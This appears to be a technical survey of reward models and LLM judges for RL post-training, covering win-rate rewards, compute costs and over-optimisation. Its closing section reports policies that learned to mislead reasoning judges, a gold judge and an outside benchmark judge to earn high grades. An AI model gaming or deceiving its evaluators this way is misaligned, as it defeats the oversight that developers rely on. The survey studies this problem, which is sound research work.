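With the 3B scorers, training on the judge's token probability produced a policy only 0.9 points better than training on the scalar model's score, a difference that could easily be due to chance on a test of 805 prompts. Counting wins added another 5.0 points. The token probability after written reasoning is usually close to 0 or 1, so it mostly just separates the eight responses into those that beat the reference and those that lost to it.

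Counting wins also takes more judgments, 28 per prompt instead of eight. When the researchers gave the probability method the same number of judgments, it reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. But the repeated judgments apparently compared each response with a single reference, while counting wins compares it with seven others. Averaging the probabilities over the seven other responses would have shown whether the improvement comes from counting wins or from comparing against more responses.

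The comparison with the scalar model is less controlled, because the judge also learned from the annotators' written explanations. On tests with fixed answers, the gains from counting wins instead of using probabilities depended on the judge's size. The MATH-500 score rose from 44.8% to 45.6% with the 3B judge and from 41.2% to 46.4% with the 8B judge. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, rose by 2.0 points with the 3B judge and 3.7 with the 8B judge, but no policy in the table scored above the starting policy's 55.4%.

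### Win rates within the group

The judge compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response's reward is its win rate, the share of the other responses that it beats. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used this reward for its pairwise judges. Four responses with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins get rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

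*RRC* multiplies the number of wins by 0.1 instead. GRPO's rescaling cancels this factor unless another reward is added. For policies that reason first, *RRC* adds 1 for correct formatting, so a malformed response that beats all seven others gets 0.7, less than the 1 given to a well-formed response that loses to all of them.

When the verdicts are consistent, four responses always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they are almost identical in quality or very different. The win counts then can't reflect how far apart the responses are, although the paper argues that they do. Scalar scores retain some of this information. GRPO rescales them too, but two responses with nearly equal scores still get nearly equal advantages if a third is much worse.

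Inconsistent verdicts can cause the opposite problem. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win and the policy learns nothing. To handle this, *RRC* collects several votes on each pair and looks for the order that overrules the fewest votes. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The method accepts the most lopsided result first, then the next, and skips any result that would complete a cycle. The resulting order is A, B, C, which overrules C's narrow win over A. Leaving this step out lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result by 0.6 points with the 3B judge and 1.9 with the 8B judge. The step always imposes an order, even if the cycle reflects a real conflict between criteria.

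### Anchor responses

*RRC* also tests anchors, a fixed set of responses that a reference policy writes before training. The judge compares each new response with every anchor, and the reward depends on how many it beats. Two equally good responses can now get the same reward. However, once the policy improves enough that all its responses beat every anchor, they all get the same reward and GRPO has no training signal. This cannot happen when the reward counts wins against other responses in the group.

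The researchers prefer a fixed reference policy because anchors from the current policy would improve along with it, which would lower the reward for an unchanged response. This matters less with GRPO than they suggest, because all eight responses in a group are compared with the same anchors, so subtracting the group's average reward removes much of the shift. Eight to 16 anchors were enough for substantial gains, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly.

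The paper presents anchors as the method that needs less computation, but its calculation contains an error. It correctly gives the number of pairs among m responses as m(m−1)/2, then says this grows as m log m. Elsewhere it correctly calls the growth quadratic. Going from 8 responses to 16 raises the number of comparisons from 28 to 120. For 100 responses, an example *IRPM* also uses, the number is 4,950, while m log₂ m is about 660. A sorting algorithm can achieve m log m by skipping comparisons whose results are implied by earlier verdicts, but this depends on the verdicts being consistent. Merge sort, for example, orders eight responses with at most 17 comparisons.

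Scoring m responses against n anchors takes m × n comparisons, which is fewer than win counts need only when n is below (m−1)/2. For eight responses, that means at most three anchors. *RRC* used eight anchors in its main experiments, which makes 64 comparisons, compared with 28 for win counts. Yet it reports 10.6 hours of training with anchors and 13.2 hours with win counts. Writing the anchors in advance cannot explain this, because the comparisons still take place during training. Using eight votes per comparison multiplied the number of judgments by eight but added only 1.2 hours with anchors and 2.0 with win counts. The reported times are therefore a poor guide to how much work either method takes.

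### A tournament and a Bradley–Terry fit

Counting wins gives a response the same credit for beating a weak response as for beating a strong one. A Bradley–Terry fit takes the opponents into account by finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. If every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks the responses in the same order as their win totals, so it is mainly useful when some pairs are never compared or some verdicts count for more than others.

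Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, used such a fit to train agents that repair software. Automatic tests decide whether an attempt succeeds, but on hard tasks every attempt may fail, leaving GRPO with identical rewards. The researchers therefore put the correct repair in the prompt of the policy itself and had it compare pairs of failed attempts at the same task. For each pair, the policy chose the attempt that made more progress and rated its preference as slight, clear or strong, which gave the comparison a weight of 1, 2 or 3 in the fit. A regularisation term prevents an attempt that wins every comparison from getting an infinite score.

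The researchers then standardised the scores and set those within 0.5 of the average to zero, so that small differences would not affect training. They turned the rest into rewards between −0.15 and 0.15. Suppose four failed attempts have standardised scores of 1.1, 0.3, −0.1 and −1.3. Their rewards are 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. A successful attempt gets 1, so no failed attempt can outscore it. But if these four attempts make up the whole group and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the best and worst get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, so the small rewards can still cause large updates.

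After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter policy solved 34.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% for one that learned from the tests alone. A 32-billion-parameter policy improved from 34.4% to 35.5% with 270 steps, a difference within the variation between evaluation runs. Random rewards of the same size did not reproduce the gains. Wu and colleagues did not compare the fit with plain win counts, so the benefit may come from the additional verdicts rather than from how the fit combines them.

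### IRPM

Developers can avoid the conversion by training a judge that scores each response separately. *IRPM* trains such a judge using only preference pairs. The judge reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. During training, it critiques and scores the preferred and rejected responses four times each.

Each critique of the preferred response earns +1 if its score is higher than the rejected response's average score, and −1 otherwise. Each critique of the rejected response earns +1 if its score is lower than the preferred response's average. If the annotator marked the preference as "much better", the score must also differ from the other response's average by at least one point. Malformed output loses a further 0.5.

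Suppose the judge scores the correct answer to the train question 8, 7, 4 and 9, for an average of 7, and the wrong answer 5, 3, 8 and 4, for an average of 5. The correct answer's 4 is below the wrong answer's average, and the wrong answer's 8 is above the correct answer's average, so the critiques that gave those scores get a reward of −1. The others get +1. GRPO computes advantages separately for the two sets, so in each set the mistaken critique gets −1.73 and the other three get +0.58. J1's pointwise judge also learns from whether the preferred response scores higher, but IRPM uses an average, which makes the reward less sensitive to one unusual score.

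The researchers also tried a reward closer to the Bradley–Terry model, the average of σ(s_c − s_r) over the other response's four scores, where s_c and s_r are the scores for the chosen and rejected responses. Training with this reward collapsed. The reward keeps rising as the gap between the scores widens, even when the responses are already in the right order, so the judge's scores moved towards the ends of the scale. The simpler reward stops rising once a score passes the threshold.

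*IRPM* compares several scorers trained from Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 pairs:

| Scorer | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry loss | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

IRPM and the scalar model both score one response at a time, so comparing responses side by side cannot explain IRPM's 5.5-point lead. Reasoning accounts for part of the lead, since training an 8-billion-parameter version to give scores without critiques lowered its average from 74.0 to 71.6. Scoring responses separately left IRPM 0.9 to 1.9 points behind pairwise judges of that size trained with the same number of sampled judgments.

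Ties are another drawback. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging two judgments reduced ties to 2.3% and raised average accuracy over four test sets from 77.2% to 79.6%. With eight judgments, ties fell to 0.5% and accuracy rose to 81.4%, but the judge had to write eight times as much text.

### The cost of scoring eight responses

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge wrote 982 tokens per judgment on average. The table uses this length for all the reasoning judges, although a pairwise judge may write more because it compares two responses.

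| Method for eight responses | Forward passes or judgments | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 0 |
| Label-only pointwise judge | 8 | 8 |
| Pointwise reasoning judge | 8 | 7,900 |
| Pairwise reasoning judge, one response as reference | 7 | 6,900 |
| Pairwise reasoning judge, all pairs | 28 | 27,500 |
| Pairwise reasoning judge, all pairs in both orders | 56 | 55,000 |
| Pairwise reasoning judge, eight anchors | 64 | 62,800 |

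Most of the compute goes to writing an analysis and comparing pairs, and little goes to generating the verdict as tokens. A label-only pairwise judge would still need 28 short runs, while a label-only pointwise judge uses about as much compute as a scalar model.

Using one of eight responses as the reference takes few comparisons, but it gives the other seven only two possible rewards, and they all get the same one if the reference is the best response. Sampling opponents doesn't always reduce the number of comparisons. *IRPM* describes a judge called RRM that compares each of eight responses with four others, which makes 32 comparisons, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair once.

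Shorter analyses also take less compute. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on shorter analyses, and its agreement with the gold judge fell from 89.3 to 86.0 at about 200 tokens per judgment and to 79.9 at 43 tokens. A 14-billion-parameter judge that output only a label reached 87.8.

### Measured costs

Token counts overstate the difference in arithmetic, because every scorer also reads the prompt and response. If these take 1,000 tokens, a pointwise judge that writes 982 more does only about twice the arithmetic of a scalar model of the same size. The judge takes more than twice as long, though, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

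*IRPM* measured times for three scorers built from Qwen3-32B. Training each scorer took eight AMD MI300X GPUs, and each reinforcement learning run used eight for the policy and eight for the scorer. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Scorer | Training the scorer (hours) | Training the policy (hours) | Scoring time per step (seconds) | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley–Terry loss | 21 | 38 | 133 | 776 |
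| RM-R1, pairwise | 60 | 108 | 560 | 2,208 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 210 | 1,408 |

IRPM took the longest to train because it writes critiques of both responses in every pair, but policy training took 61 fewer hours with IRPM than with RM-R1. A developer who reuses the scorer trains it only once, and each further policy run would take 24% longer with IRPM than with the scalar model.

These timings do not show whether the extra time produces a better policy. In a separate experiment, policy training with IRPM raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro from 47.9% to 54.0%, and averaging four judgments per response raised it to 56.6%. IRPM did better than a scalar model in that experiment, but the scalar model was an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork version trained on different data. The scalar model trained from Qwen3-32B would have been a fairer comparison.

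*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports a larger computing burden. Training the policy took four machines with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, and running the reasoning judge took four more such machines, half the total hardware. A run of 1,200 steps lasted about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours in total.

Pairwise judging took about six times as long on the same hardware, so the researchers kept those experiments small. Comparing every pair of eight responses once takes 3.5 times as many judgments as scoring each response separately, and comparing every pair in both orders takes seven times as many. The sixfold increase is closer to seven than to 3.5, which suggests they used both orders.

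### The cost of training data

Generating written judgments adds to the compute needed to train a judge. In the same study, gpt-oss-120b wrote analyses of about 164,000 training examples. If these were as long as the analyses written by the judge trained on them, they totalled roughly 160 million tokens.

Training the reasoning judge then took 20 to 30 hours of SFT on eight GPUs, followed by 20 to 40 hours of reinforcement learning on 32. The total was 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, or a tenth to a fifth of one policy run. The label-only judges skipped the reinforcement learning stage, but their grades came from the same resource-intensive analyses.

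*IRPM* needs no written judgments and uses only 21,000 pairs, compared with 26 million for Skywork-Reward-V2. But those pairs are only about half of the dataset that NVIDIA's annotators labelled, because *IRPM* dropped very long inputs and all pairs with weak preferences. Removing the weak preferences raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's average from 70.7 to 72.9, so some of the annotators' labels made this method perform worse.

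### More judging or more samples

Computation used for judging could instead generate more responses. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares these options for problems with a definite answer. One method samples many solutions and takes the most common answer, without a judge. The other has a reasoning judge assess each solution several times and picks the one with the highest average score.

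Their measure of cost for S solutions with V judgments each is:

C = S(1 + λV)

Here λ is the length of a judgment relative to a solution, which was 2 for the trained judges. With 32 judgments per solution, generating and judging a solution takes 65 times as much computation as generating it alone, so four judged solutions take as much as 260 unjudged ones. The trained Llama judge matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it was less efficient when the computation for judgments was included.

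| Model and test | Compute for judging to match voting | Best gain from judging | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

Judging becomes worthwhile once sampling more solutions stops improving accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B, majority voting levelled off at about 128 solutions, because further samples no longer changed which answer was most common. A judge can still find a correct solution that appears only rarely. The benefit was therefore greatest on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the most difficult MATH questions. A trained judge needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that a prompted one did to reach the same accuracy.

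The gains are uncertain because the MATH results come from 128 problems, where 3.8% is about five problems. For developers who use a judge, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of judgments per solution as the compute budget C grows. In their fit for Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of judgments per solution as C^0.39, so a developer with ten times the compute should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each one about 2.5 times as often.

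The result applies mainly to mathematics and similar tasks, because majority voting cannot be used for essays or advice, where no two responses are the same. The comparison also omits a scalar reward model, which could pick out a rare correct answer too and would add only one forward pass per solution.

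## Over-optimisation of scalar reward models

Generating more samples or training a policy for longer helps only while a higher score means a better response. A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others, and selecting for high scores favours the overrated ones. The more responses a developer selects from, the more the highest-scoring one tends to be overrated.

A reward model's average accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to the errors that matter after optimisation. Suppose that one in 1,000 ordinary responses contains a phrase to which the reward model gives a very high score, regardless of the response's quality. This fault would barely affect measured accuracy, because only about one pair of responses in 500 would contain the phrase. Best-of-16 selection would pick a response with the phrase for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for 63%. Reinforcement learning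 would make the phrase more common with each update, until most responses contained it.

Optimisation also produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that superficial signs of quality dominate the score where training data is sparse.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotators with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to score pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.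 Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* later repeated this design with generative judges.

As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

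KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy, the fitted curves are:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The researchers chose both forms by trial and error. The best-of-n form, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning form cannot hold close to d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there.

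With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve gives:

| d | KL divergence | Samples | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. At d = 3, which corresponds to choosing from 22,000 samples, the gain is a quarter below its peak and no higher than when choosing from six.

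The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more gently. At twice its peak distance, it still has 61% of its maximum gain for any α and β, whereas the best-of-n curve has returned to zero at twice its own peak distance. However, the same distance can represent different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further for the same improvement, partly because some changes to a policy add to the divergence without affecting either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

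### Why the gold score falls

Random error alone would slow the improvement without reversing it. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The expected quality of a response with score s is then:

E[X | s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and error have equal variance, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. On average, half of any increase in the score is error and the other half is quality.

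A fall in the true score requires something other than random error, such as a pattern that stops holding outside the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will keep adding text after more text stops being useful. Gao and colleagues think that failures of this kind account for most of the β term, whereas random error would make α smaller than the proxy score implies. This interpretation fits their curves, but they did not test it separately.

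### Model size and data size

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could move further before the gold score fell. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.125 would move the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and double the maximum gain. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

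Proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data raised the gold score, though Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons was much better.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed a formula for the effect of data. They treat the true quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N), and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. This leads to an upper bound on the gain of any policy within a KL divergence of K:

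gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data support no further gain.

To test how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The first two fits are too close to tell apart, but both imply that the score rises slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%.

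The good fit is weaker evidence for the theory behind it, because the theory assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about any others, whereas real reward models generalise from features that many responses share. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it does not predict how fast the gold score falls after the peak.

### KL penalties and fresh labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. It also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores at a given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

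Early stopping is still useful, but a developer without a gold model cannot see where the peak is. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted divergence grow with log(pM). This gives the direction of the adjustment, but p is a theoretical quantity that would be hard to measure.

Another option is to pause training at intervals, collect new labels on the policy's current responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to calculate the benefit, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds would raise the gold score by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, the predicted gain rises from 1.2 with a single reward model to 4.0 with four rounds. They did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

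### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, usually by averaging. If only one member overrates a response, the others reduce the effect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) used ensembles in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. Policies still produced responses that every member overrated.

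Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse why. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is:

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Four models with independent errors would cut the variance to a quarter of a single model's. In the researchers' tests, a panel of four reduced it only as much as about 1.5 independent models would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 1.8 independent ones.

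Lowering the reward when ensemble members disagree does not protect against errors they all share. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, this causes no disagreement. The scores alone cannot show whether long answers are better or just overrated, so detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a known answer or a human rating.

Afrin and Shihab also measured the benefit on grade-school mathematics, with 32 candidate solutions for each of 120 problems. At least one candidate was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing the candidate with the highest average score from five reward models gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems, which was 2.8 percentage points higher than the mean result for the five models used individually (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). More complex ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on the plain average. The policy was very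 weak, with only 3% of its solutions correct, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger policies.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports over-optimisation in a policy trained on mathematics against several evaluators at once. The evaluators were language models that assessed the solutions, not scalar reward models. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. Late in training, accuracy fell while the combined reward kept rising.

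### Joint training on preferences and ratings

A reward model may be harder to exploit if it also has to predict separate qualities such as correctness and verbosity. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) describes a reward model with two linear layers on the same language model. One layer outputs a single score and is trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the other outputs a rating for each attribute and is trained by regression. The two losses are added together, and each can use different prompts and responses. Both update the shared language model, so what it learns from the ratings can also improve the single score.

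The researchers trained reward models from Google's Gemma-2B. They used them for best-of-n selection, with up to 405 samples, and to train a policy of the same size with PPO. The prompts came from a different dataset than the reward models' training data. A 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained on the dataset that supplied the prompts, scored the responses.

Joint training produced the highest gold scores under both PPO and best-of-n. An earlier method, GRM, adds an SFT loss to reward model training. Its gold score rose under PPO but fell in best-of-n as the number of samples grew. ODIN, which separates quality from length, showed the opposite pattern, so a method that works under one form of optimisation may fail under the other. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked well under PPO but did worse than the ordinary reward model in best-of-n.

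The jointly trained model did about as well when the researchers used only its single score and ignored the ratings, which suggests that the benefit comes from the shared body of the model. They also prove that a high single score r guarantees an average rating of at least c·r − ε, where c and ε are constants. The proof adds little, because the theorem assumes bounded features. This bounds both scores, so a large enough ε would make such a guarantee true of almost any model.

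### Using the policy's hidden states

R2M, introduced in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), updates the reward model during training without the cost of collecting new labels. It gives the reward model the policy's hidden states for each response, which change as the policy changes. An added attention layer combines them with the reward model's own hidden state, and the influence of the policy's hidden states grows over the run.

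After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a preference pair. It trains the attention and scoring layers on these pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss, plus a term that widens the score gaps within the group. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which keeps the extra computation small.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with RLOO. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

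| Reward model during training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.6 |
| Fixed | 30.2 |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.8 |
| R2M with noise in place of the hidden states | 26.4 |
| R2M | 38.2 |

The R2M policy's answers were 8% shorter on average than those of the policy trained with the fixed reward model, so longer answers do not explain the gain. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

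The improvement in accuracy is surprising, because the new training pairs come from the reward model's own scores. If it overrates a response, that response can become the preferred one in the next update. The noise result suggests that the hidden states supply useful information, but the method does not ensure that this information corrects the errors the policy exploits. Huang and colleagues cite the higher rewards and larger KL divergence under R2M as signs of effective training. Both also occur in over-optimisation, so the win rates are better evidence.

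### Adversarial retraining

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that looks for a reward model's errors before a policy can exploit them. It generates good responses that the reward model scores too low and bad ones that it scores too high.

For the first kind, a policy trained on the preference data proposes its most likely next tokens, and the method picks the one that minimises:

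r(text so far) − a · log π(token)

The first term steers the response towards a low reward, and the second term, weighted by a, keeps it fluent. The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens. For the second kind, a policy trained on reversed labels proposes the tokens, and the method picks those that raise the reward.

The researchers do this for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, that is about 2,100 of 42,537 pairs. They keep a new response only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original pair. They then add it to the training data with the correct label and retrain the reward model.

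To test robustness, they altered responses by adding unnecessary text, capitalising or repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the accuracy of the retrained models less than that of ordinary reward models. Retraining did not reduce accuracy on unaltered responses or the quality of policies trained with PPO and DPO. However, a policy can find far more weaknesses during a long training run than these four alterations cover.

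### Trained policies and synthetic gold models

These studies differ in whether they trained a policy and in how they checked the result:

| Study | Optimisation | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalties (Gao and colleagues) | PPO | Synthetic gold model |
| Data size (Aouad and colleagues) | Best-of-n and reweighted samples; no trained policy | Synthetic gold model |
| Ensembles (Afrin and Shihab) | Mainly best-of-n | Known answers |
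| Joint training (Zhang and colleagues) | Best-of-n and PPO | Synthetic gold model |
| R2M (Huang and colleagues) | RLOO and GRPO | Chat and summarisation benchmarks |
| REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang) | Best-of-n, PPO and DPO | Language-model ratings and automatic text measures |

A synthetic gold model can score every stage of a run, so researchers can locate the peak in the gold score. The R2M results compare finished policies, so they show a better outcome but not whether over-optimisation began later. However, the proxy and gold models are both language models and may share errors. If they do, the gold score would keep rising while real quality fell.

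A gold model also cannot reveal differences between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

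## Over-optimisation of generative judges

A gold model cannot reveal errors it shares with the proxy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) reports an example with generative judges, in which one policy learned to produce outputs that both the judge used to train it and the gold judge scored too highly.

### Three policies and one gold judge

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, and the judges under test came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The researchers avoided a Qwen model as the gold judge because it might have been biased towards other Qwen models. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, so the same base model could be trained as a reasoning judge or a label-only judge. The researchers trained label-only judges with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but limited the reasoning judges to 8 billion because of their cost.

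Each judge then supplied the reward for GRPO training of three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The runs lasted up to 1,200 steps and used about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not been trained on. At intervals, the training judge and the gold judge both graded the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. Preliminary runs had produced answers written to manipulate the grade, so the judges were instructed to treat such answers as very poor.

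Every policy trained against a label-only judge ended up hacking it. Most reached the training judge's maximum grade of 9 while their gold scores fell, as Gao and colleagues had found with scalar models. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising along with the training score. It rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested that the policies had learned a new way to get high scores. The researchers read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that it consistently got its grades by misleading the judge. They rewrote the instructions for the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, several times to add rules against this behaviour, but it still gave high grades.

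The deception also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. In Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, and 39.1% on hard technical prompts. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that NVIDIA had trained further scored 36.4% and 8.2%, respectively.

A smaller experiment with pairwise judges gave similar results. After training, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of comparisons, and a label-only judge on 90.0%. When trained against the label-only judge, the Llama policy hacked it and got worse according to the gold judge. When trained against the reasoning judge, the policy again learned to deceive, and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. The score on hard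 prompts was much higher than in the previous experiment. This may be because the policy was trained on comparisons, the format that Arena-Hard uses, but its judge was also twice as large.

The two Qwen policies did not reach the same level, which the researchers attribute to the base models. They analyse only outputs from Llama policies, so it is less clear how the Qwen policies gained.

### Agreement with the gold judge

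The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 ordinary examples, using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The values here are multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, label-only, with rubrics | SFT on grades | 89.72 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning | SFT on the gold judge's analyses, then GRPO | 89.34 | Kept rising |
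| 14B, label-only | SFT on grades | 87.82 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.99 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning | SFT on the gold judge's analyses, then GRPO | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.10 | Fell |

The 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the gold judge's analyses and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone agreed with the gold judge about equally often, but only the former led to high gold scores. As with scalar models, accuracy on ordinary responses did not predict what happened under optimisation. The paper gives the latter judge's figure, 85.99, for another 8-billion-parameter judge as well, so one of the two entries could be a copying error. The conclusion doesn't depend on that figure, because both 14-billion-parameter label-only judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did,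 and the policies still hacked them.

For the judge in the first row, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each prompt. These rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9 and helped the trained one slightly, but they did not stop the hacking. Giving a judge the gold judge's criteria therefore could not replace training it on the gold judge's reasoning.

Training against judges that wrote longer analyses produced stronger policies. Policies hacked the 8-billion-parameter judge most severely when its analyses averaged 43 tokens. At 200 tokens the policies were stronger, especially the one trained from Qwen2.5, but on average they were still weaker than those trained against the judge that wrote about 980. The judges also differed in their training examples, because the researchers kept only those on which a shorter analysis had led the gold judge to the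 same grade as a long one. This left the briefest judge with 125,000 examples instead of about 164,000, and probably with the easier ones.

A KL penalty made no useful difference. The researchers tried four weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter label-only judge and the Llama policy, and the hacking was similar in every run.

Reasoning did not guarantee a high gold score either. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold score peaked higher than with a label-only judge of the same size and then fell, though by less. An untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before grading soon gave the policies high grades, while their gold scores barely improved.

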